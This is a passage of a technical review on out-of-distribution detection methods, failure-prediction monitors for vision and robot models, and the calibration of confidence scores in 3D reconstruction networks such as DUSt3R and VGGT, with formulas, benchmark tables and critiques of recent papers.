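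Silent failures are the most likely to be missing from incident records. The Thai clinics could count every photograph the system refused, but a wrong "no disease" result looks the same as a correct one until a specialist checks the image or the patient's sight gets worse. If a system makes 100 visible and 100 silent errors, and people record all of the visible ones but only 5 of the silent ones, silent errors will seem rare, at about 5% of the records, even though they were half of all errors.

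The incidents above come from roads, schools and clinics, and none from photogrammetry, perhaps because a duplicated hedge on a map doesn't usually injure anyone or trigger a report to a regulator. Surveyors could estimate how often such errors occur by independently measuring a random sample of sites, including those where the reconstruction looks perfect. If they checked 300 sites and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all sites had one.

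## Tests of methods that detect unfamiliar images

The quality check in the Thai clinics only had to detect dark and blurry photographs. OOD detection is harder because a detector should also flag sharp, well-lit photographs of things that nobody anticipated. Most detectors reuse numbers that a classifier already computes, so a developer can add a detector to a trained network.

### Confidence and energy

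The simplest detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, uses the classifier's top softmax probability as its score and flags any image that scores below a threshold:

s(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ

The usual baseline is still the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest probability a network assigns to any class. This score should be lower for unfamiliar images. For example, a network trained on cows, deer and horses should spread its probability over all three when the photograph shows a tractor.

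Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, so MSP cannot distinguish strong evidence for a cow from weak evidence for anything. The energy score keeps the level:

s(x) = log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The energy score is close to the largest logit, so it is low only when every logit is low. Many papers define energy with the opposite sign. The table shows both scores for four images with invented logits.

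| Image | Logits for cow, deer, horse | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a field | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 8.0 |
| Brown calf, half hidden | 8, 7, 1 | 0.73 | 8.3 |
| Tractor | 2, −4, −5 | 0.997 | 2.0 |
| Antelope | 2, 9, 1 | 0.999 | 9.0 |

An MSP threshold of 0.9 flags the calf, which is a familiar animal, and accepts the tractor and the antelope. An energy threshold of 5 flags only the tractor. Both scores miss the antelope because it has the features the network uses to recognise deer.

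### Distances and altered activations

The last layer computes the logits from features, also called activations, which are often hundreds or thousands of numbers per image. Some detectors check directly whether these features resemble those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance compares them with the average features μ_c of each class c and takes the closest match:

D(x) = min_c (e − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)

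Here e is the list of features for the new image and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within classes. If the features vary independently, D is a sum of squared distances, each measured in standard deviations. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 1. An image that differs from the class average only in the first feature, by 10 units, gets D = 1, while an image that differs only in the second, by 3 units, gets D = 9.

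Nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance from an image to its k-th closest training image in feature space, so they don't have to assume a shape for each class. They resemble the rule that Garov and Chaudhuri analysed, which accepts any image close enough to a training image. However, two images that look very different to a person can have nearly the same features.

Activation shaping changes the features before the network computes the logits and the energy score. ReAct caps every activation at a limit b, because strange images sometimes produce a few extremely large ones:

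ãⱼ = min(aⱼ, b)

ASH sets the smaller activations to zero, and one version of it, ASH-S, also enlarges the rest. SCALE keeps all the activations and multiplies them by exp(r), where

r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the activations above a chosen percentile)

If the activations are 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the upper half count as large, r is 10/8 and the factor is about 3.5. The factor helps if activations are spread more evenly for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, because familiar images then get a larger factor and a higher energy score.

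In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) point out that the formula fails when activations can be negative, as they can in many newer networks. For activations of 5, 3, −4 and −5, r is −1/8, and the factor of 0.88 shrinks the activations instead of enlarging them. Their method, RAS, avoids this by using only the order of the activations. It replaces the largest with the average largest activation on familiar images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. If the averages are 6, 3, 1 and 0, an image with activations of 2, 9, 1 and 4 gets 1, 6, 0 and 3.

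### Outlier exposure and image-text models

Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The developer collects images that belong to none of the classes and adds a second term to the loss:

L = average loss on familiar images + α × average loss on outliers

Training teaches the network to give each class the same probability for every outlier, such as 0.1 with ten classes. The weight α determines how much this goal counts compared with classifying familiar images correctly. The developer hopes the network will also be uncertain about unfamiliar images that differ from the outliers.

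Image-text models such as CLIP have information that a classifier trained on a fixed list of classes lacks. To match an image with a caption, CLIP turns both into lists of numbers and measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them. A detector can apply softmax to the similarities for all the class names and use the top probability as its score. CLIP normally multiplies the cosines by 100 first, so for two classes with cosines of 0.30 and 0.20, the top probability is 0.99995. MCM, a widely used CLIP detector, leaves out this factor. The top probability is then 0.52, and differences between images remain visible in the scores.

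NegLabel, another CLIP detector, adds words unlike any class name to the list of labels. If "tractor" is one of them, a photograph of a tractor matches "tractor" better than "cow", and the total probability of the animal classes drops.

Scores that summarise a whole image can average away a small but decisive difference, such as the texture that separates a bucket from a basket. Scoring small patches preserves the difference but adds noise. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) instead compare meaningful parts, such as an object's body and handle, and check whether the parts fit together. They report that their method reduced FPR95 by about 55% on a benchmark of similar bird species.

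*COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities from three classifiers and measures how spread out the result is. The classifiers are an ordinary network trained on the listed classes, CLIP with class names as captions, and a single layer trained on CLIP's image features. Disagreement between them helps detection because it spreads out the average. For example, if the ordinary network gives "deer" a probability near 1 and CLIP does the same for "horse", the average is split between the two classes, although each classifier strongly favored one.

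### The OpenOOD benchmark

Detectors are hard to compare when each paper uses different unfamiliar images, so OpenOOD provides shared datasets and trained networks. When ImageNet's 1,000 classes are the familiar ones, its near-OOD test uses photographs that look much like ImageNet's but show other kinds of objects. The far-OOD test uses images that also differ in appearance, including close-ups of textures and nature photographs from iNaturalist.

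The full-spectrum test makes the familiar images harder to recognize by adding corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and the newly collected ImageNetV2. A detector should ignore these changes in appearance (covariate shift) and flag only new kinds of object (semantic shift), so it should accept a drawing of a dog but flag an ordinary photograph of an object outside the training classes.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compare their results with those on the OpenOOD leaderboard. The table shows the AUROC for ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, which COOkeD combines with a large CLIP model.

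| Detector | Near | Far | Full-spectrum average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.666 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.711 | 0.902 | 0.639 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 | 0.736 |
| SCALE | 0.814 | 0.965 | 0.768 |
| COOkeD | 0.817 | 0.952 | 0.754 |
| CombOOD | 0.952 | 0.902 | not reported |

CombOOD has the best near-OOD result by a wide margin, but it is the only method in the ImageNet comparison that does better on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues could not include it in their further tests because of implementation problems, so this result needs an independent check.

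All the other detectors do much better on far-OOD images. All five with a full-spectrum result get worse when the familiar images include drawings and damaged photographs, so they evidently respond to changes in appearance as well as to new classes. A detector with an excellent far-OOD score could therefore flag many photographs from a new camera that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

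On the full-spectrum images, COOkeD classified 74.3% of the familiar objects correctly, compared with 54.4% for ResNet-50 alone. AUROC does not measure this advantage, but in practice it leaves fewer mistakes to detect. COOkeD also had the best average AUROC on two smaller benchmarks, with 0.949 for 200 ImageNet classes and 0.915 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. However, CLIP's web-scale training data probably included many of the "unfamiliar" objects, so these images may be new to ResNet-50 but not to CLIP.

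CLIP is less useful for subjects that are rarer on the web. When the familiar classes were types of texture, such as "striped", no existing CLIP detector in the comparison had an AUROC above 0.70 on textures outside those classes. COOkeD reached 0.81 because it also uses classifiers trained on textures.

A detector's results also depend on the classifier it is attached to. Guglielmo and Masana tested activation shaping on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and with two more accurate classifiers, ConvNeXt-B and the transformer ViT-B/16. Each cell gives the average AUROC and FPR95.

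| Detector | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 0.840, 50.5% | 0.594, 93.3% | 0.724, 88.5% |
| ReAct | 0.872, 42.5% | 0.809, 64.1% | 0.791, 66.2% |
| ASH-S | 0.897, 35.1% | 0.269, 99.7% | 0.227, 98.7% |
| SCALE | 0.904, 34.0% | 0.652, 76.5% | 0.686, 89.5% |
| RAS | 0.866, 40.9% | 0.849, 45.3% | 0.815, 55.2% |

ASH-S is second best with ResNet-50 but far below chance with the other two networks, whose activations can be negative. With ViT-B/16, reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 0.227 to 0.773, but a developer would need unfamiliar images to discover that the score was backwards. RAS is much more consistent and has no settings to tune. The researchers tuned the other shaping methods on a separate set of unfamiliar images.

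In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods on OpenOOD and another benchmark. They report that only their own method ranked in the top three for every dataset and network. They also derive the best way to shape activations from assumptions about the unfamiliar images. Capping large activations suits noisier images, while removing small activations suits images whose activations have more extreme values. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' proofs that no detector can work for every kind of unfamiliar image.

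### How many alarms are right

When out-of-distribution images are rare, most alarms are false even with a good detector. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are out of distribution and the detector has an FPR95 of 30%, slightly better than SCALE's with ResNet-50. It flags 70 of those 100 images and 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495, so only 12% of its 565 alarms are correct.

In general, if a share q of the images is strange and F is the FPR95, then

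share of alarms that are right = q(1 − F) / (q(1 − F) + 0.05(1 − q))

Improving the detector has a limited benefit because the threshold, which by definition rejects one familiar image in 20, causes most of the false alarms. Even with F = 0, the detector would flag the 495 familiar images along with all 100 strange ones, so 17% of its alarms would be correct.

A developer can choose a stricter threshold, but FPR95 does not measure how many strange images the detector would then miss. Suppose the scores of familiar and strange images follow bell curves of equal width. An FPR95 of 30% then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.94. A threshold that rejects only 0.7% of familiar images would cause 69 false alarms instead of 495, but would catch only about 39 strange images instead of 70. About 36% of the alarms would be for strange images.

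Whether it is good enough for 12% of alarms to be correct depends on what happens after an alarm. A biologist sorting camera-trap photographs could check the 565 flagged images in about an hour and find 70 of the 100 unexpected animals, which would take far longer without the detector. A car that braked hard at every alarm would be dangerous, because most of the alarms would be false.

### Uncertainty is not unfamiliarity

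Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas cannot fix the main problem, which is that the scores don't measure whether an image comes from a different source than the training data. Logit-based scores measure whether a classifier is uncertain which listed class applies, and feature-based scores measure whether an image has unusual features. An image can come from an entirely different source even if the classifier is not uncertain and the image's features are not unusual.

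In one test, a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Detection methods can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones. When an ImageNet photograph shows objects from several of the classifier's categories, the classifier is uncertain which one to name, even though the photograph comes from its own training source. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from images of objects outside its categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

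Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the error comes from the features themselves by training a linear classifier on labeled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with correct labels, which a real detector would not have, the classifier could not separate the two groups completely. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

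Their evidence on choosing features is more convincing. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best revealed a particular set of strange images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that worked best for unlisted objects made the same network worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist photographs. A developer therefore can't tell which directions to keep without knowing what the strange images will be.

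More training data helps, but detection still often fails. On a difficult set of unlisted objects, using the largest logit as the score gave an FPR95 of 80% with ResNet-50 and 45% with the largest DINOv2 model. Li and colleagues point out that some other networks did well on this set because their pretraining included the larger ImageNet collection that the unlisted objects came from.

They also criticise detectors that measure disagreement between several plausible versions of a network. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, the versions would converge and stop disagreeing, even though unfamiliar images would still exist. They show this for a single trainable layer on top of fixed features. It need not hold for whole networks, which can agree on every familiar image and still disagree on unfamiliar ones, as the work on underspecification shows.

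A more basic limitation of adding an "anything else" class is that the network can miss unfamiliar objects that are more like a known class than like the examples of anything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but could not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

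Outlier exposure can make a classifier less accurate. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outliers from other classes. Adding outliers improved detection on most sets of objects outside CIFAR-10's classes, but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in new or corrupted photographs. A network trained to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images may also do so for a familiar object in an unusual setting, such as a cow on a beach.

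This result comes from one small architecture and one set of outliers, so the size of the loss may differ elsewhere. The loss is also avoidable, since COOkeD improved both detection and accuracy under covariate shift by adding information from CLIP. The critique applies most clearly to a classifier trained only to separate a short list of classes. Even there, detectors can be useful when unfamiliar images produce unusual features or low logits, as many in OpenOOD do.

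### Red ink and black ink

A detector can also miss a conspicuous object because of its colour. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) named this effect after a psychology experiment. People counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the game. Later experiments found that people notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles what they are watching.

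Anthony and colleagues trained networks to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions, using only photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They tested whether detectors flagged photographs that contained ink or charts. The lesions were reddish brown on average, so black ink looks less like the training images than red ink does. With the Mahalanobis distance, however, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

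The study covers 40 detectors and seven benchmarks, including photographs of pills and metal nuts. On the skin photographs, the average AUROC of feature-based detectors was 0.071 lower for artefacts that differed in colour from the lesions than for those with similar colours. The difference was only 0.015 for confidence-based detectors, but their scores were lower to begin with. None scored above 0.76 on the reddish colour charts, where the best feature-based detector reached 0.97.

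Red and black charts might differ in more than colour, so the researchers recoloured them digitally. Most detectors still did worse on charts whose colours were unlike those of the lesions.

An experiment with chest X-rays provides the best evidence that the effect depends on which features the network has learned to use. Researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright in an X-ray. The unfamiliar images contained a small added square, and the Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, it detected dark squares better than bright ones.

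The weighting in the Mahalanobis distance may explain this. It discounts differences in features that already vary a lot among familiar images, as in the example with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Anthony and colleagues found that the directions in feature space that responded most to an artefact's colour tended to have high variance, so a large change of colour can add little to the distance.

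Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions reduced the gap for several detectors. The researchers identified these directions using colour charts, but removing them also helped with ink, a different artefact. Varying the colours of the training images was less reliable. It reduced the gap for some detectors and widened it for others, and the strong version lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

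These missed artefacts also affect the diagnosis. The classifier was about 20 points less accurate on photographs with purple ink than on ordinary ones, and 9 points less accurate on those with black ink. However, the pill and nut benchmarks had only 18 and 16 strange images, and the study excluded large colour charts because detectors found them easily in any colour. It also did not test CLIP, so it does not show whether detectors based on image-text models have the same weakness.

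### High likelihood for strange images

Some detectors use generative models, which seem better suited to the task than classifiers because they learn which images are probable instead of how to separate classes. Such a detector estimates the probability density p(x) of an image and flags low values, but it can miss unfamiliar images. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

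An image can have high density without being typical. Suppose familiar images are pure noise, with each of 3,072 pixel values drawn independently from the same bell curve. The image with the highest density is uniformly grey, because every value is at the peak of the curve. Its density is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of a typical noisy image, yet random draws would almost never produce it.

A detector could instead flag images with atypical features, but someone still has to choose which features matter. A test of contrast would flag the grey image because it has far too little variation, but a test of brightness would not, because the image's average brightness is normal.

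Li and colleagues also show that a perfect model of familiar images need not be the best detector. What matters is the ratio

p(x | strange) / p(x | familiar)

and a model trained only on familiar images estimates just the denominator. In their example, familiar inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and strange ones come from a curve of the same width, a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers flags those far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, flags the largest numbers and has an AUROC of 0.921.

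With real images too, a statistical model of ImageNet features became better at detecting unlisted objects when Li and colleagues made it fit the familiar data less well. They also tested a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on ImageNet. It failed badly at detecting textures but did reasonably well on iNaturalist photographs. It could often remove added noise from textures accurately without having trained on them, so its errors did not show that the textures were unfamiliar.

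Generative models may still be useful in some cases. In Anthony's study, 39 of the 40 detectors performed worse for dissimilar colours on at least one of the three skin benchmarks. The exception was a detector based on how well a diffusion model reconstructs an image.

### Predicting mistakes instead of unfamiliarity

Users often care less about whether an image is unfamiliar than about whether the system will get it wrong, and the two can differ. *VLA-Scope* (2026) reports 1,400 simulated runs of OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, with changes such as new backgrounds, camera positions, lighting or instructions. OpenVLA succeeded in 751 runs and failed in 649. A perfect OOD detector that stopped the robot in every changed run would have prevented all 649 failures, but it would also have stopped the 751 runs that succeeded.

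One alternative is to train a monitor on examples of the system's mistakes. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) does this for YOLOv8, a network that finds objects in photographs. A photograph counts as unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network, and learns to make the two similar for safe photographs and dissimilar for unsafe ones.

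The monitor rejects photographs in which YOLOv8 has probably missed someone, but it does not find the people YOLOv8 missed. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the photographs each monitor accepted, with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Average of six unusual styles or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
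| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Trained failure monitor | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the failure monitor does much better than detecting unfamiliarity, which hardly helps because YOLOv8 misses people in familiar scenes too. On cartoons, sketches, tattoos and the other unusual images, the monitor is only slightly better than nearest neighbours, and YOLOv8 still misses about two thirds of the people in the images that the monitor accepts. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for both ordinary and new kinds of images, but the paper's results do not support this for the new ones.

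The monitor may also work partly by rejecting crowds. A photograph of 20 people counts as unsafe if YOLOv8 misses one, so crowded scenes are more likely to be labelled unsafe. Rejecting them would raise the share of people YOLOv8 detects in the remaining photographs, but a robot that stopped in every crowd might be of little use. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their all-or-nothing label may be too coarse. 3D reconstruction networks give finer-grained scores, with a separate confidence value for each pixel.

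For robots, the monitor must also warn in time. Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a simple classifier, or probe, on OpenVLA's internal activations to recognise the last steps before a failure (*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*). Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. Within the failed runs, the probe separated the last 15 steps before failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972.

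In runs with an unaltered camera image, the same probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run. The warnings were short and covered only 2.6% of the steps, but a run has so many steps that even a low rate per step can produce several interruptions. The robot failed in 43 of the 100 unaltered runs, so some of these warnings may have been justified rather than false alarms.

The probe would probably score below its AUROC of 0.972 in new situations. Mahato and Ren trained and tested the probe on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so it may have recognised particular runs. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. They also report no failures in 100 runs with altered colours but 43 failures without any alteration, which is hard to explain and may point to an error in the experiment.

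*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a stricter design. It sets the warning threshold on separate runs and tests the probe on tasks not used to train it or set the threshold.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) compares failure predictions made at different points in a run by returning a simulated robot to saved moments and letting it continue several times from each. As a run went on, the predictions generally became more accurate, but the robot's chance of recovering fell. An early warning can therefore prevent more failures than a late one, even if it catches fewer. Suppose an early warning catches half of all failures while 80% are still recoverable, and a late one catches 90% when only 20% are. If the robot recovers whenever it still can, the early warning prevents 40% of all failures and the late one prevents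 18%.

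## Tests of confidence and consistency checks in 3D reconstruction

DUSt3R, VGGT and related networks output a confidence score with every 3D point. A user can discard points with low scores or check whether predictions from different photographs agree. Both checks remove many errors, but some errors, such as a duplicate tree trunk, can pass them.

### How a network learns its confidence

Wang, Leroy and colleagues (2023), in *DUSt3R*, introduced the confidence score because some pixels, such as those showing sky or translucent objects, have no well-defined 3D position. *Fast3R* (2025) gives another reason, which also matters for branches: the laser scans used as training labels often miss glass and thin structures, and a low confidence limits the influence of such faulty labels. The training loss is

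L = Σᵢ (Cᵢ eᵢ − α log Cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the distance between the predicted and correct positions of pixel i, as a fraction of the average distance of the scene's points from the origin. Cᵢ is the confidence, which is always above 1, and α is a constant. A low confidence reduces the weight of the error in the first term but raises the second term, so the loss penalizes every pixel the network marks as uncertain.

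For one pixel, the loss is smallest when C = α/e. The network does not know e in advance, so it can only learn an average over training pixels with similar features. As Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, the best confidence is then

C = α / (average training error of similar pixels)

Suppose α is 0.2 and the average distance is 10 m. If the network misplaced hedge-like pixels by an average of 10 cm during training, e is 0.01 and their confidence is 20. An average error of 50 cm would give a confidence of 4.

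The training data contains no target confidence values for pixels. The formula uses only training errors, and the network has no correct positions for a new scene. In a new garden, pixels with the same features therefore still get a confidence of 20, even if the network now puts the hedge 3 m from its true position.

VGGT uses a similar loss, with one confidence for its depth maps and another for its point maps. It gives no confidence for its camera estimates.

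### VGGT on the DTU benchmark

In *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT*, Hillemann, Langendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested these scores on 15 scenes from DTU, a benchmark of objects that a robot arm photographed indoors from 49 or 64 positions. A structured-light scanner had measured the surfaces with an average precision of about 0.14 mm. The researchers used VGGT's direct output, without bundle adjustment.

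Removing the least confident points greatly improved the point maps, and thresholds from 1.2 to 5 gave similar overall scores. Hillemann and colleagues recommend a threshold of 2, which worked well on these scenes. They argue that confidence values C below 2 have no meaning because the network computes C = 1 + exp(x), so its raw output x is negative for those values. This argument is weak because the loss uses C, not x.

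They then split the remaining points at the median confidence and counted a point as accurate if it lay within 1 mm of the measured surface.

| Measure | Point maps | Depth maps and cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the surface | 0.74 mm | 1.53 mm |
| Share of confident points that were accurate | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Share of inaccurate points with low confidence | 61.2% | 53.9% |
| Area under the sparsification error (AUSE) | 0.34 | 0.72 |

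AUSE measures how much more slowly the error falls when a user removes the least confident points first than when they remove the points with the largest errors first. A confidence ranking that perfectly matches the error ranking scores 0.

The less confident half of the depth maps' points contained 53.9% of the inaccurate ones, hardly better than the 50% expected from random scores. The point maps did better, but judging by their figures, about 69% of the less confident points were still accurate, compared with 81% of the more confident ones. Hillemann and colleagues had already removed the points below the threshold of 2, which probably makes the scores look less useful than they are on the raw output.

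The researchers suspect that the depth maps did worse because their confidence covers only the depth, not the camera estimates that place each point in the scene.

In one scene, VGGT gave very low confidence to the windows of a model building, which are not real glass, although their error was only slightly worse than average. Hillemann and colleagues suggest that VGGT had learned during training that windows are hard to reconstruct. This behavior would be expected from a score based on the average training error of similar pixels.

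Wang and colleagues do not list DTU among VGGT's training datasets, but they do list several collections that, like DTU, contain single objects photographed from many sides. *ReVar3R* (Mahdi, Salim and colleagues, 2026) classes DTU as in-distribution without giving a reason, and VGGT's errors of about a millimetre are consistent with that. The DTU results therefore show how VGGT's confidence performs on new scenes of a familiar kind, and it may perform worse on hedges.

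### How far off the confident points are

Deng and colleagues tested seven networks on 13 datasets of rooms, streets, objects and other scenes, none of which focuses on vegetation. They converted each confidence value, C, into a predicted error, α/C, and compared it with the actual error.

The confidence scores were useful for ranking errors within an image, with a median rank correlation of 0.43 between predicted and actual error, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. VGGT had the lowest median of the seven models, at 0.21. The predicted error sizes were much less reliable. In the median case, actual errors were 2.4 times as large as predicted. The gap was usually widest for points with the highest confidence. MASt3R's errors were about twice as large as predicted at low confidence and 15 times as large at the highest confidence.

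Unfinished training does not explain this overconfidence. When Deng and colleagues trained a new confidence output for DUSt3R, the errors it predicted matched the actual errors on the training frames but were too small on other frames. They also resumed training the released DUSt3R on a dataset from its original training. The ratio of actual to predicted error fell from 2.79 to 1.10 after about 300 updates, so the loss produces the right confidence for the images the network is currently training on.

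The overconfidence returned on new scenes, even when they came from a dataset used in training. For St4RTrack, another of the networks, the ratio was 0.98 on its training scenes and 6.05 on other scenes from the same datasets. Overconfidence was no worse on datasets that no network had trained on than on the rest, so it does not reliably indicate an unusual scene for these networks.

Confidence also depends on the training labels. StreamVGGT was trained on the output of a teacher network, and its confidence correctly predicted its distance from the teacher's output. Its distance from the measured truth, however, was 2.2 times as large as predicted. Agreement with a model does not establish accuracy, as was also the case with DEFOM's depth maps of the pine forest.

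A user with some measured scenes can correct the scale. Conformal prediction, for example, widens the error intervals until they contain 90% of the errors in a set of calibration scenes. It guarantees the same coverage on average for new scenes from the same source. Without correction, the networks' 90% intervals contained 57% of the errors in the median case. The best corrections, including a conformal one, raised this to 90% across all the new scenes in a dataset combined. However, coverage was within five percentage points of the target in only about a third of individual scenes, so a user mapping a single scene could easily get coverage outside that range.

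Four refinements that gave more weight to calibration frames resembling the new frame did not help. They used confidence scores to measure resemblance, but the same score corresponded to different errors in different scenes. Finding calibration scenes with an error level matching the new scene's would require measurements from the new scene.

### Masking half of the garden

Zhong and colleagues tested the models' confidence on foliage by removing the less confident half of each model's pixels in the botanical garden. MapAnything had already left out some pixels, so this step removed only about a third of the pixels it had predicted.

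| Model | Accuracy, all points | Accuracy, after masking | Completeness, all points | Completeness, after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 0.31 m | 0.11 m | 0.68 m | 1.44 m |
| VGGT-Ω | 0.28 m | 0.06 m | 0.22 m | 1.09 m |
| Depth Anything 3 | 0.33 m | 0.08 m | 0.40 m | 1.46 m |
| MapAnything | 0.34 m | 0.17 m | 0.40 m | 0.73 m |

For VGGT-Ω, using the scores to remove half of the points raised the share of points within 3 cm of the reference from 34% to 61%. Removing half at random would have left the accuracy about the same, so the scores identify many of the errors.

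But masking must have removed whole areas of the reconstruction, because the average distance from the true surface to VGGT-Ω's nearest point grew fivefold. If the discarded points had been scattered evenly among the others, most of the true surface would still have had a point nearby, and completeness would hardly have changed. The remaining points may be enough for a robot that needs a few reliable landmarks, but not for a surveyor who has to measure the whole site.

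Some of the improvement may come from keeping nearby points, which are easier to place. Masking cut VGGT's average depth error from 17% to 5% of the true depth. But Depth Anything V2's error fell from 25% to 8% when the researchers kept only its predictions of less than 10 m, without using a confidence score. To find out what confidence adds, they would have to compare the half of VGGT's points with the highest confidence scores against the nearest half.

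Masking also failed to remove the duplicates. In the images Zhong and colleagues published, the masked reconstructions still contain repeated trunks, crowns and hedges.

### How a duplicate passes a reprojection check

The same reconstructions had also been through a cross-view filter, which keeps a point only if other photographs support it. A typical check works like this:

1. Take a pixel in photograph A and compute its 3D position from its predicted depth and camera A.
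2. Project this position into photograph B. The result is a pixel in B and the depth that the point should have there.
3. Look up the depth that the network predicted for that pixel in B. If the two depths differ by less than, say, 2%, B supports the point.
4. Repeat this with other photographs, and keep the point if enough of them support it, for example two.

Checking consistency across photographs works well against isolated errors. If the network misplaces a trunk in only one photograph, the depths it predicts from the others will differ there, and the filter removes the stray points.

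A check that counts supporting frames works badly when several photographs share an error. Zhong and colleagues kept the newer prediction where two of their 16-frame groups overlapped, so most blocks of eight consecutive frames in the final model come from a single run. Suppose one block places a trunk at 5 m and the next places it at 5.5 m. In each block, seven other frames can support a point on the trunk, so both copies of the trunk pass. Requiring nine supporting frames would remove both copies, along with everything else that only a few frames show.

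A stricter filter could also count contradictions. In the second block's photographs, the trunk at 5 m would block the view of the one at 5.5 m, which the filter could count as a contradiction against the nearer trunk. In the first block's photographs, the trunk at 5.5 m is hidden behind the other one, which is not a contradiction. The filter would therefore delete the nearer trunk, even if that was the real one. It would probably also delete many real leaves, because a small position error can move a leaf in front of a gap through which another photograph shows the background.

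### Running the network several times

If a prediction is unreliable, small changes to the photographs may alter it. *ReVar3R* therefore changes the colours slightly or shuffles the order of the photographs, runs the network again, and measures how much each point moves.

The runs must first be aligned, because a feed-forward model can return the same scene with a slightly different scale, rotation and position each time. Mahdi and colleagues show that without alignment, the measured variance of a point x is approximately

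3σ² + (s² + 2r²)‖x‖² + 3t²

where σ is the real uncertainty in each coordinate, and s, r and t are the random variations in scale, rotation and position between runs. The middle term grows with the square of the distance. A rotation of 0.1° moves a point 5 m away by less than 1 cm, but a point 50 m away by almost 9 cm, so a distant wall would look uncertain even if every run had reconstructed it correctly.

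Mahdi and colleagues tested three networks on six datasets. The simplest form of the method, which needs no measured scenes, ranked errors better than the networks' own confidence in 11 of the 18 network-dataset pairs. The full version did so in 15, but it needs some measured scenes to set its weights, and it includes the network's own confidence among the signals it combines.

The method cannot detect an error that stays the same in every run, such as a second trunk that always appears in the same place. By default, Mahdi and colleagues also align the points from each photograph separately, both to compute the score and to measure the true error. This alignment largely undoes the shift when a wrong camera estimate moves all the points from one photograph. The 15 successes are therefore weak evidence that the method would find duplicates caused by misplaced cameras.

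Disagreement between predictions can also greatly understate the error. Deng and colleagues tested Marigold, a model that can produce different depth maps from the same image. Intervals based on ten of its predictions should have contained the true depth for 90% of pixels, but contained it for only 17% to 41%, depending on the dataset.

### Detecting wrong cameras

Srinivasan and Nordström (2026), in *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, looked for a way to detect errors in VGGT's camera estimates, which come without a confidence score. They tested VGGT on 903 difficult pairs of photographs from the HardMatch benchmark, such as an aerial and a ground view of the same gate. People had marked about 11 matching points in each pair. For each point in one photograph, VGGT's camera estimates determine a line in the other photograph on which the matching point should lie. The researchers counted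 a pair as a failure if the median distance between the marked points and their lines was more than 50 pixels. VGGT failed on 35% of the pairs.

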